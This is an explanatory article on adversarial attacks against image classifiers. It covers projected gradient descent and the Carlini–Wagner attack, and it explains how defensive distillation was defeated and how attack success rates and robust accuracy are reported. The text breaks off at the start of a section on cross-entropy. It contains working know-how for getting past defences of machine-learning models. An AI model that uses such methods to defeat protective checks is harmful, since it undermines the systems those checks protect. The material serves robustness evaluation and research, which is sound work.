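# Why optimisation-based adversarial attacks do not succeed on every input, and how their success rates are reported

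## What an adversarial attack tries to do, and what its success rate counts

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows a picture of a pig that an image classifier labels "airliner" because of added noise too faint for a person to see. Szegedy and colleagues first reported the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since found it in audio classification, malware detection and language processing.

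An adversarial attack is a program that starts from an ordinary input and searches nearby for one the model gets wrong. Most attacks search by optimisation, changing the input step by step to increase a numerical measure of how wrong the model's output is. They often succeed, but rarely on every input. When an attack fails, the model may classify everything near that input correctly, or the attack may have increased the wrong measure or stopped too soon. A published success rate does not distinguish between these cases.

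### Scores, budgets and threat models

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and returns one of K labels. A neural network does this by computing a raw score for each class, known as a logit, and picking the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

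Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It keeps the order of the scores, so it never changes the predicted label.

An attack can only be judged against stated rules, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls the threat model and divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients, while a black-box attacker has to work from the model's outputs or from a substitute model. The capability that matters most here is how much the attacker may change the input.

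That limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and it is stated in a norm, which is a way to measure the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. Moving one coordinate up by 0.1 and another down by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞ and about 0.14 in ℓ2. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞, so each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may move by at most 8. The budget is meant to be small enough to leave the true label unchanged, so that any change in the predicted label is the model's error. Carlini and colleagues concede that such norms match real attackers poorly, but defend using them because they define the problem precisely and because a model that fails even this test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones.

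### Two versions of the problem

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, set out two problems an attacker can pose. One asks for the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ that the model misclassifies

The early L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner attacks take this form. The other fixes the budget in advance and accepts any error inside it:

find a misclassified x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

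If the nearest error lies at distance d, an attack with budget ε can succeed if and only if d ≤ ε. The two problems call for different reporting. With no limit on the change, an attacker can always turn the pig into an actual airliner, so a working attack succeeds every time and its success rate is uninformative. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the mean or median distance for unbounded attacks, or declaring a threshold and counting anything beyond it as a failure. Neither problem can usually be solved exactly for a neural network, so attacks approximate the solution.

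### Why attacks optimise a stand-in

An adversarial attack tries to raise a classifier's error on an image from 0 (the label is right) to 1 (the label is wrong). Gradient methods can't maximise this error directly, because it stays at 0 until the image crosses a decision boundary, where it jumps to 1. The slope is zero everywhere else, so it gives no direction towards the boundary. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual solution, which is to replace the error with a smooth function, here called the relaxed objective.

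The most common choice is the cross-entropy loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the true class y. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write it in terms of logit differences, which makes its behaviour easier to see:

cross-entropy = ln(1 + Σ exp(z_i − z_y)), summed over the wrong classes i

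Every wrong class contributes to the sum, whether or not it is anywhere near winning. The margin ignores all of them but the strongest:

margin = (highest logit among the wrong classes) − z_y

With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, the cross-entropy is about 0.41 and the margin is −1. A positive margin means the input is misclassified. Some papers flip the sign. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) minimise a margin that is negative when the input is misclassified. They prefer it to cross-entropy because logits respond more linearly to changes in the input than probabilities do.

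Maximising the margin also gives a guarantee that maximising cross-entropy does not. Robey and colleagues prove that if the largest margin within the budget is positive, the input with that margin is an adversarial example, and that otherwise no adversarial example exists within the budget.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack for a fixed budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the reference method for both attacking and training networks. With an ℓ∞ budget, it runs as follows.

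1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the relaxed objective with respect to the input. The model's weights stay fixed.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every coordinate by a step size α in that direction.
4. Clip any coordinate that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget, and keep pixels within their valid range.
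5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check the label.

Each update, leaving aside the valid pixel range, is

x_new = clip(x_old + α · sign(gradient), x − ε, x + ε)

where x without a subscript is the original input. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε and stops. PGD is slower, but it recomputes the direction as it goes, so it can follow an objective that curves. It can also start again from a new random point, and a thorough attack does this many times.

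An attack's settings limit which inputs it can reach. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, the basic attack of Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3, a step size of 0.01 and 40 steps. Each pixel can therefore move at most 0.4 in one run, but its allowed range is up to 0.6 wide. When the range is that wide, a pixel that starts near one edge cannot reach the other.

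### Three reasons for a failed attack

Suppose the run ends and the label is still right. Three things can have happened:

- No adversarial example exists within the budget.
- The relaxed objective has its maximum at an input the model still classifies correctly, so even a perfect search would return a correct answer.
- An adversarial example exists and the objective would have led to it, but the search did not get there.

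A classifier small enough to work by hand shows how the first and last of these differ. Its inputs are two numbers, x1 and x2, and it computes

f(x) = x1 − 2·x2

The classifier outputs A if its score is positive and B if it is negative. The attacker may move each coordinate by up to 0.1. The worst change for an input of class A is to lower x1 by 0.1, which reduces the score by 0.1, and raise x2 by 0.1, which reduces it by another 0.2. The score can therefore fall by at most 0.3. The MIT lecture notes give the general rule for linear models: the score moves by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 0.1 × (1 + 2).

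The input (0.6, 0.2) scores 0.2. Moving it to (0.5, 0.3) lowers the score to −0.1, which flips the label. The input (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.5, and the same move lowers its score to 0.2, which is still class A. This arithmetic proves that no attack within the budget can flip its label. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. The nearest error is at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.2 / 3, or about 0.067, from the first input and about 0.167 from the second, so only the first input has an error within the budget.

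When PGD runs on (0.6, 0.2), starting from the input itself with a step size of 0.025, each step lowers the score by 0.075, from 0.2 to 0.125, then 0.05, then −0.025. PGD finds the error on the third step. An attacker who stops after two steps reports a failure on a vulnerable input, and anyone who sees only the result can't tell that failure from the one on (0.9, 0.2).

This toy example has only two classes, so it cannot show a misleading objective. With a single wrong class, cross-entropy equals ln(1 + exp(margin)), which increases with the margin, so both reach their maximum in the same place. With three or more classes, the maxima can be in different places, because several wrong classes that each come close can produce a higher cross-entropy than one wrong class that narrowly wins.

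Linear models may also help explain why small budgets do so much damage to image classifiers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If their weights in a linear score averaged 0.1 in absolute value, a budget of 8/255 per number could shift the score by about 9.6.

Attacks commonly miss errors in practice. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to attack an MNIST network trained to resist it. The network's accuracy was 93.2% against a search with 40 steps and one start, and 89.3% against a search with 100 steps and 20 starts. The network, the images and the perturbation budget were the same, so at least 3.9% of the test images had an adversarial example that the shorter search missed. Uesato and colleagues found far larger gaps in published defences. One defence, which cleaned up images before classifying them, had 75% accuracy in its original evaluation and 0% under their attack. They call the gap between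 a model's true vulnerability and what a given attack reveals the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

Some attacks fail because of bugs in their code. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that the PGD code in four widely used software libraries returned the last point of the search even when only an earlier point had fooled the model. They list six ways an attack can fail, including too few steps and missing or random gradients, and give an automatic check for each.

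A useful check is to raise the budget until an error must exist. If every pixel may move by half its range, the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can tell grey squares apart. An attack that still fails at that budget is flawed, whatever the model. Passing the checks does not prove that the attack is strong enough, and Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger one may still succeed when none of their warning signs appears.

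### What the rates count

In an example experiment, a model correctly classifies 90 of 100 test images before any attack. The attack then makes it misclassify 63 of those 90, leaving 27 classified correctly. Four different rates can describe this result.

| Rate | Images counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90 correct without an attack | 100 | 90% |
| Attack success rate | 63 flipped | 90 | 70% |
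| Robust accuracy | 27 still correct under attack | 100 | 27% |
| Error under attack | 10 wrong from the start, 63 flipped | 100 | 73% |

These are the definitions that Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, give for the success rate and robust accuracy, and Dong and colleagues use the same denominators for untargeted attacks. The table assumes that the attack leaves the 10 misclassified images alone and that they count as errors. Under that convention the rates are tied together:

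robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Here that is 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27. The formula offers a quick check on published results. For one CIFAR-10 network, Jung and Szyller report a clean accuracy of 84.22%, a robust accuracy of 49.43% and a success rate of 41.31%, which satisfy the formula. Subtracting the robust accuracy from 100% would give 50.57%, not the reported success rate. As *RobustBlack* (2024) points out, success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% only when the model makes no errors before the attack.

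*RobustBlack*, a comparison of black-box attacks, prefers the success rate for precisely this reason: it does not penalise a model for errors it makes without any attack. That is reasonable when the subject is the attack. When the subject is the model it can mislead badly. Jung and Szyller also tested a network trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that makes certificates easier to obtain, and there the attack succeeded on only 14.80% of the correctly classified images. It sounds much safer than the network above. But its clean accuracy was 35.94%, and its robust accuracy was 25.82%, about half the other network's. (Those two accuracies imply a success rate of 28%, not 14.80%, so the figures in that row cannot all come from the same attack on the same images. Either rate is below the first network's 41.31%, yet the CROWN-IBP network has the lower robust accuracy.)

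The denominator can change even within one paper. For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide by all the test images, including those the model got wrong before the attack. An image that already had the target label counts as a success if it keeps that label. Carlini and colleagues note that papers also differ on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified input. A success rate without a stated denominator is therefore ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters more when clean accuracy is lower.

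### Upper and lower bounds

For a fixed budget, the true robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example nearby. Melis and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so in practice the time needed can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Programs called complete verifiers can compute it for some small networks. For the rest, researchers have to bound it from above and below.

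An attack that succeeds proves that an adversarial example exists. An attack that fails proves nothing, so the images that survive may include some vulnerable ones, and their share can only be too high. A certificate proves that no adversarial example exists, but the failure to find a certificate proves nothing either, so the certified share can only be too low. Hence

certified share ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ share that survives attack

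Suppose a verifier certifies 20 of the 27 surviving images in the example. The true robust accuracy is then between 20% and 27%, and a perfect attack would succeed on between 63 and 70 of the 90 correctly classified images, or 70% to 78%. Nobody knows which of the three reasons, or which combination of them, explains why the attack failed on the other seven images.

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that stronger attacks lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. Combining attacks also lowers it. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining them image by image, so that an image counts as robust only if every attack failed on it. If a second attack flips 60 of the 90 images, including 5 that the first attack missed, the total rises to 68 and robust accuracy drops from 27% to 22%. Reporting only the better attack would leave out those five.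 A weak attack can only make robust accuracy look too high, whereas a random sample of test images can make ordinary test accuracy look too high or too low.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses the inequality to check its certificates, because a certified share above the surviving share would have meant an error in the proofs or the code. The comparison requires both shares to have the same denominator. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certified accuracy, which is a share of all inputs, with a survival rate among correctly classified inputs only. It warns that the two figures have different denominators and use different norms. It then attributes the gap between them, up to 30 percentage points, to conservative statistics in the certificates, though the different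 denominators alone would produce some gap whenever the model makes errors without an attack.

The gap between the two bounds depends heavily on how the network was trained. Melis and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network with certification in mind and tested it at a budget of 2/255. A verifier certified 65.20% of the images, and 68.38% survived AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, so about 3% survived the attack but could not be certified. They trained another network on adversarial examples alone, without regard to certification. At 8/255, 41.99% of the images survived the attack, but the verifier certified none of the first ten it tried, with 1,000 seconds for each, and the researchers estimated the certified share at about zero. These two figures don't show whether the network is nearly as robust as the attack suggests or far less so.

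## L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner: trading a small change against a wrong label

The first attack on deep neural networks, described in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), searched for the smallest change that makes a network give an image a chosen wrong label, with no upper limit on its size. A solution always exists if the network gives the chosen label to at least one valid image, because the attacker could replace the original with that image. If the attack fails, the cause must be the relaxed objective or the search.

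### Replacing the label condition with a penalty

For an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, a change r and a target label l, the problem is:

minimise ‖r‖₂ such that the network labels x + r as l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1

The limits on the pixels are easy to enforce. The condition on the label is hard, because it gives a gradient method no direction to move in. Szegedy and colleagues dropped that condition and added a penalty instead:

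minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel between 0 and 1

The loss is the cross-entropy for the target label l, which is low when the network assigns l a high probability. The attack minimises the sum with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves, and is named after that method.

The constant c sets the price of distance in terms of loss. In the printed formula it multiplies the distance, so a large c keeps the image close to where it started. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attached it to the penalty in their own attack, and the rest of this section follows them:

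minimise distance + c·f(x + r)

If c is too small, the cheapest option is to leave the image almost unchanged, and the attack fails. If c is too large, the distance hardly counts, and the attack succeeds with a larger change than it needed. Nobody knows the right value in advance, so the attack solves the problem many times with different values of c and looks for the smallest one that produces the target label. (Szegedy and colleagues also describe a search for the minimum c, which makes sense only if c multiplies the loss.)

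The best value for the trade-off constant varies greatly from image to image. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST and found best values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a 65,536-fold range. Networks trained to resist attacks often needed higher values than ordinary networks.

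Szegedy and colleagues state that the penalty method gives the exact answer when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is also a global one. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex, so the method only approximates the answer.

### A search that fails for every c

A one-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Let the change be a single number r, and let the attack succeed when the penalty f(r) is 0. The penalty follows straight lines between these values:

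| r | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(r) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The nearest successful change is at r = 1. The attack starts at r = 0 and takes small downhill steps on |r| + c·f(r). A small step s to the right adds s to the distance |r| and 2s to the penalty f(r), so it increases the total whatever c is. A step s to the left also adds s to the distance but takes s off the penalty, so it lowers the total only if c is greater than 1. If c is 1 or less, the attack fails because it never leaves 0. If c is greater than 1, it moves left and stops at −0.5, where the penalty starts to rise again, so it also fails.

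| c | Total at r = −0.5 | Total at r = 0 | Total at r = 1 | Descent stops at | Lowest total at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 100 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

The reason for the failure depends on c. When c is below 1, the total is lowest at r = 0, where the label is still right, so the attack would fail even with a perfect search. When c is above 1, the total is lowest at r = 1, where the attack succeeds, so it fails only because the search doesn't get there. Raising c further doesn't help, but changing the starting point does. From r = 0.6, the penalty falls steeply as r increases, and the search reaches r = 1 for any c above 0.25. Carlini and Wagner start their attack from several random points near the image for this reason.

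A convex penalty removes the trap. If f(r) were 1 − r up to r = 1 and 0 after that, minimisation starting at r = 0 would move directly to the nearest success, at r = 1, for any c above 1.

### What 100% success leaves out

Szegedy and colleagues attacked several small MNIST networks, the image classifier AlexNet and a large network trained on YouTube images. For every sample they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye. If their approximate method ran into such traps, they did not stop it from succeeding, though it may not have found the smallest change that would cause an error.

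As with any unbounded attack, the success rate alone would have meant little. Carlini and colleagues note that on MNIST the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. Replacing a digit with a real example of another class therefore takes only a moderate change, and we would learn nothing about the network from an attack that always succeeded at distances near 9. The result of Szegedy and colleagues is interesting because their distances were much smaller. They report the root-mean-square change per pixel, which can be converted to an ℓ2 distance by multiplying by 28, the square root of MNIST's 784 pixels.

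| MNIST model | Test error without attack | Average change per pixel | As an ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Classifier on top of an autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

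The attack brought all six models down to 0% accuracy on the training images, so its success rate was the same on each, but the size of the changes it needed differed by a factor of 2.4. The model that required the largest changes was also the least accurate, misclassifying a fifth of the test images even without an attack.

The small adversarial changes worked because of their direction. For the network with 100 units per layer, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times the size of the adversarial changes, produced only 5% errors.

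Another of their experiments shows how strongly the success rate depends on the size of the change. They fed adversarial examples made for a network trained on half of the data to a second network of the same design, trained on the other half. The second network misclassified 5.9% of them. When they enlarged the changes from 0.062 per pixel to 0.1, it misclassified 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

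For these reasons a curve of success against distance is more informative than a single rate. An attack that looks for the smallest change provides the whole curve in one run: sort the adversarial examples by distance, then count how many fall within each budget. Rony and colleagues did this for three MNIST networks, taking the closest result from three attacks for each image. Without a limit, the attacks succeeded on every image for all three networks. With a limit, the networks look very different:

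| MNIST network | Accuracy within ℓ2 distance 1.5 | Accuracy within ℓ2 distance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.8% | 9.2% |
| Trained by Mądry and colleagues to resist PGD | 67.3% | 38.6% |
| Trained by Rony and colleagues on their own attack | 87.2% | 74.8% |

An unbounded success rate is still useful as a check on the attack, because anything below 100% points to a mistake. The designers of AI-Guardian, a defence against adversarial examples, reported that attacks stayed below 30% success even at an ℓ∞ distance of 2.0. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) points out that this distance is twice the entire range of a pixel, so the attacks must have been applied incorrectly. The 2023 paper's attack reached 92% targeted success at a distance of 0.25 and cut the model's accuracy to 0%.

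### Seven penalties on one network

Carlini and Wagner tested how much the choice of penalty matters. They required the penalty f to be 0 or less exactly when the network gives the target label, and they compared seven candidates on the same MNIST network with 1,000 random instances. For each candidate they tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 optimisation steps each. The results below are for the wrong class that was hardest to reach.

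| Penalty | Built from | Success rate | Mean distortion, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | cross-entropy loss, shifted by a constant | 100% | 7.76 |
| f2 | highest other probability minus the target's, at least 0 | 18% | 2.93 |
| f3 | a smooth version of f2 | 17% | 3.09 |
| f4 | 0.5 minus the target's probability, at least 0 | 24% | 3.55 |
| f5 | logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 6.42 |
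| f6 | highest other logit minus the target's, at least 0 | 100% | 6.03 |
| f7 | a smooth version of f6 | 100% | 6.20 |

The table describes f1 and f5 only loosely because their printed formulas do not meet the paper's condition. The penalty f4 is stricter than the condition, since with ten classes the predicted label can have a probability well below 0.5. The distortions are probably squared ℓ2 distances, although the paper doesn't label them that way. The mean distortions for f6 are 1.94 for the easiest target, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest, and their square roots are close to the 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 that the paper later reports for its finished ℓ2 attack.

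The network and the method were the same in every row, and the attack with f6 found an adversarial example every time. We therefore can't infer anything about the network from the failures with f2, f3 and f4. Someone who had tried only f3 might have reported that the network resisted 83% of attacks. Too few steps probably didn't cause the failures, since each attack could take up to 200,000.

Success also depended on how the attack kept pixels between 0 and 1. The results above used a change of variables, in which the attack optimises an unrestricted number w and sets the pixel to (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies in the valid range. When Carlini and Wagner instead clipped the pixels after each step, the success rate rose from 18% to 53% for f2 and from 17% to 59% for f3. The success rate for f6 was 100% with both methods.

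### Why probabilities make a poor penalty

The weak penalties f2, f3 and f4 all use probabilities directly, and a probability is nearly flat when it is close to 0 or 1. Suppose there are two classes, and the target's logit starts 14 below the other. Let the gap close steadily as the image changes, reaching 0 at r = 1. The target's probability is then

p(r) = 1 / (1 + exp(14·(1 − r)))

At r = 0 the probability is about 0.0000008 and its slope is about 0.000012. At r = 1 the probability is 0.5 and its slope is 3.5.

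If f in the sum |r| + c·f(r) is f4, which is 0.5 − p(r), the first step lowers the sum only if c times the slope of p exceeds 1, so c has to be at least 86,000. Once the image reaches r = 1, a c of 0.29 would be enough, so the value needed to start the attack is about 300,000 times too large. The distance term |r| then has almost no effect. This does no harm in one dimension, where there is only one way to go, but an image has hundreds of dimensions, and the attack moves in the direction in which the penalty falls fastest, however far that takes it.

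With f6, the penalty equals the gap, 14·(1 − r), until the gap reaches 0. The slope is constant over that range, so any c above 0.071 takes the attack to r = 1.

Carlini and Wagner found this pattern in real networks. They followed straight lines from images to their adversarial examples and saw the target's logit change almost linearly, with correlations above 0.9. The average gradient of f1 was 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. For f4, the average c found by the attack was about a million. They apply this explanation to f1 and f4, and it probably covers f2 and f3 too.

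They also call cross-entropy the worst performer of the seven, which their table does not bear out. There f1 succeeded on every instance, at somewhat greater distances than f6, while f2, f3 and f4 mostly failed. (Cross-entropy has a separate weakness under a fixed budget, where its maximum can lie at a correctly classified input.)

Even the best penalty, f6, needs a suitable c. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. The smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best c's result in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. These figures compare the attack with its own best result. Researchers could measure the true minimum only later, on MNIST networks small enough for a complete verifier to handle.

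### Averages over successes only

Of the seven penalties in the table, f2 has the lowest mean distortion, less than half that of f6. But f2 failed on 82% of the instances, and its mean excludes them. The remaining instances are likely to be the easy ones, where a small change is enough.

Mean distance can be misleading when it is computed only over successes. In a made-up example with five images, one attack finds adversarial examples at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Another finds them for the first two images only, at distances 1.2 and 2.4. The second attack is worse on every image, yet its mean distance over successes is 1.8, compared with 3 for the first.

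The same effect can make an improved attack look worse. When clipping raised the success rate of f2 from 18% to 53%, its mean distortion rose from 2.93 to 18.90. Some of that increase may come from less efficient changes on the easy instances, but the mean now also included many harder ones. Carlini and Wagner state in the caption that their means cover only successes, so readers can take the success rate into account when comparing distortions.

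Rony and colleagues compared the full Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST with a version that used less computing time, and the mean distances were even more misleading. Against the hardest target, the full attack succeeded every time, with a mean ℓ2 distance of 2.54. The reduced version, with a single value of c and 100 steps, had a similar mean of 2.61 but succeeded only 31.7% of the time.

One remedy is to report the median distance over all images, counting each failure as a very large distance. For untargeted attacks, Rony and colleagues assigned failures the distance to a uniform grey image. DeepFool, an older attack that treats the network as linear at each step, succeeded on 75.4% of MNIST images. Its mean distance was 1.97 over successes, and its median was 2.29 over all images. For the full Carlini–Wagner attack, which never failed, the mean was 1.40 and the median 1.41. *Smooth Adversarial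 Examples* (2019) keeps the mean over successes, on the grounds that distortion has no meaning for a failure. But it labels the figure a "conditional average distortion" and plots success against distance alongside it.

An attack that succeeds on every image doesn't necessarily find the shortest distances either. Rony and colleagues designed an attack that uses neither a penalty nor c. It places the changed image at a set distance from the original and takes gradient steps, reducing the distance by 5% whenever the network is wrong and increasing it by 5% whenever the network is right. On the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, this attack succeeded on 99.6% of images, with a mean distance of 1.84. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on all of them, with a mean of 2.08. Within a distance of 1.5, the network's accuracy was 73.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack alone and 67.3% under the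 attacks combined. So for at least 5.7% of the images, the Carlini–Wagner attack missed an adversarial example within that distance, despite its 100% success rate.

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports a larger gap on an MNIST network from the same group, with a median distance of 1.15 for its own attack and 3.24 for Carlini–Wagner.

### Defensive distillation, 2015 to 2017

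Defensive distillation, an early defence, seemed to stop almost every attack but failed completely within about a year. Its results are now of historical interest, but how it failed is still instructive.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a method for compressing large networks into small ones. It relies on a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before exponentiating:

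p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network with a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Use it to replace the label of each training image with a full set of probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same size on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

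"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" tested defensive distillation on 100 MNIST images, trying to turn each into each of the nine wrong digits, for 900 attempts. The attack, JSMA, uses gradients to pick a few influential pixels and changes them as much as possible. It could change at most 112 pixels, about a seventh of the image. It succeeded in 95.89% of attempts on an ordinary network and 0.45%, or about four attempts, on a network distilled at temperature 100. On CIFAR-10, distillation reduced the success rate from 87.89% to 5.11%. The defence hardly affected accuracy on unmodified images.

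Distillation at temperature 100 increased the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908, out of 10,000. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had become smoother, meaning that small changes to an image affected its output less. They wrote that the defence "does not start an arms race", since existing attacks were designed to be close to optimal against any model, but acknowledged that other attacks, including L-BFGS, might still work.

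*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) added a test with the fast gradient sign method. Distillation at temperature 100 reduced the attack's success rate on MNIST from 88.03% to less than 1.5%. This attack relied on the same gradients as the one that had already failed, so the second failure was not the independent support for distillation that it appeared to be.

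That month Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed what had happened to those gradients. During training, the softmax divides the logits by a temperature of 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. In use, the temperature is 1, but the logits stay large. Their absolute values added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it.

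In the two-class example above, multiplying the logits by 100 leaves the nearest error at r = 1 but increases the starting gap from 14 to 1,400. The target's probability falls to about 10⁻⁶⁰⁸, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers these networks use, so the computer rounds both the probability and its gradient to 0. Multiplying that gradient by c still gives 0, so no value of c can help the attack find the error.

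An attacker can avoid this problem by dividing all the logits by 100 before computing gradients. The division doesn't change the order of the logits, so every label stays the same and any adversarial example found this way also works against the real network. Carlini and Wagner made this change to JSMA, along with two smaller ones, and succeeded on 96.4% of images against a distilled network, changing 36.4 pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, but they warn against comparing the two figures because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

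Another version of JSMA uses logits instead of probabilities. Its gradients do not vanish, but it still fails on distilled networks because it treats changes in all logits as equally important. It rejects a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel would raise another class's logit by 15, even when that class's probability would remain practically zero. Distillation makes these irrelevant changes larger.

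In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks with three new attacks based on f6, one for each distance measure. All three succeeded every time on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This 100% is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.45%, because JSMA had stopped at 112 pixels and the new attacks had no limit. But the mean distances show that the limit made little difference, since on MNIST the new attacks changed an average of 19 pixels for a random target and 36 for the hardest one.

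| Mean change for a random target | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ distance | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances rose by roughly 80%. The success rates did not reflect this increase because they were all 100%. The changes to the images were still tiny. An ℓ2 distance of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each colour value by less than 3 on the scale from 0 to 255.

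Two further experiments support the view that distillation had disabled the attacks without making the network much more robust. Carlini and Wagner first trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as in the original paper, but the mean distance their ℓ2 attack needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). They then made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, pushing the target class's logit well above the others, and tried them on a distilled network. When the gap between logits was large enough, every example fooled the distilled network too. This attack uses no gradients from the distilled network, so vanishing gradients don't protect against it.

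Dividing the logits by the temperature made L-BFGS and JSMA work again on distilled networks, but the fast gradient sign method still failed. Carlini and Wagner write that they could not explain why.

The defence's designers accepted the result in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2017). They write that attackers can evade the defence and attribute its early success to gradient masking, meaning that it destroyed the gradients that attacks relied on without reducing the model's errors. They proposed a new version and tested it with both direct attacks and examples made on other networks. If the new version masked gradients, the transferred examples would have an unusually high success rate. The two kinds of attack succeeded at about the same rate.

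*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that simpler targeted attacks, older than Carlini and Wagner's, also get past the original defence.

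## Why the highest cross-entropy loss can still be a correct answer

An attack that maximises cross-entropy within a fixed budget can fail even with a perfect search, because the network may still correctly classify the input with the highest loss. Robey and colleagues explain how this can happen and propose an attack that maximises the margin instead.

### An upper bound helps only whoever lowers it

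Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 (about 0.69) is an upper bound on the classification error, which is 0 or 1 for each image. If the average loss over a set of images is 0.07, at most about 10% of the predicted labels are wrong. Someone who trains a classifier to a low average loss therefore knows that it makes few errors on those images.

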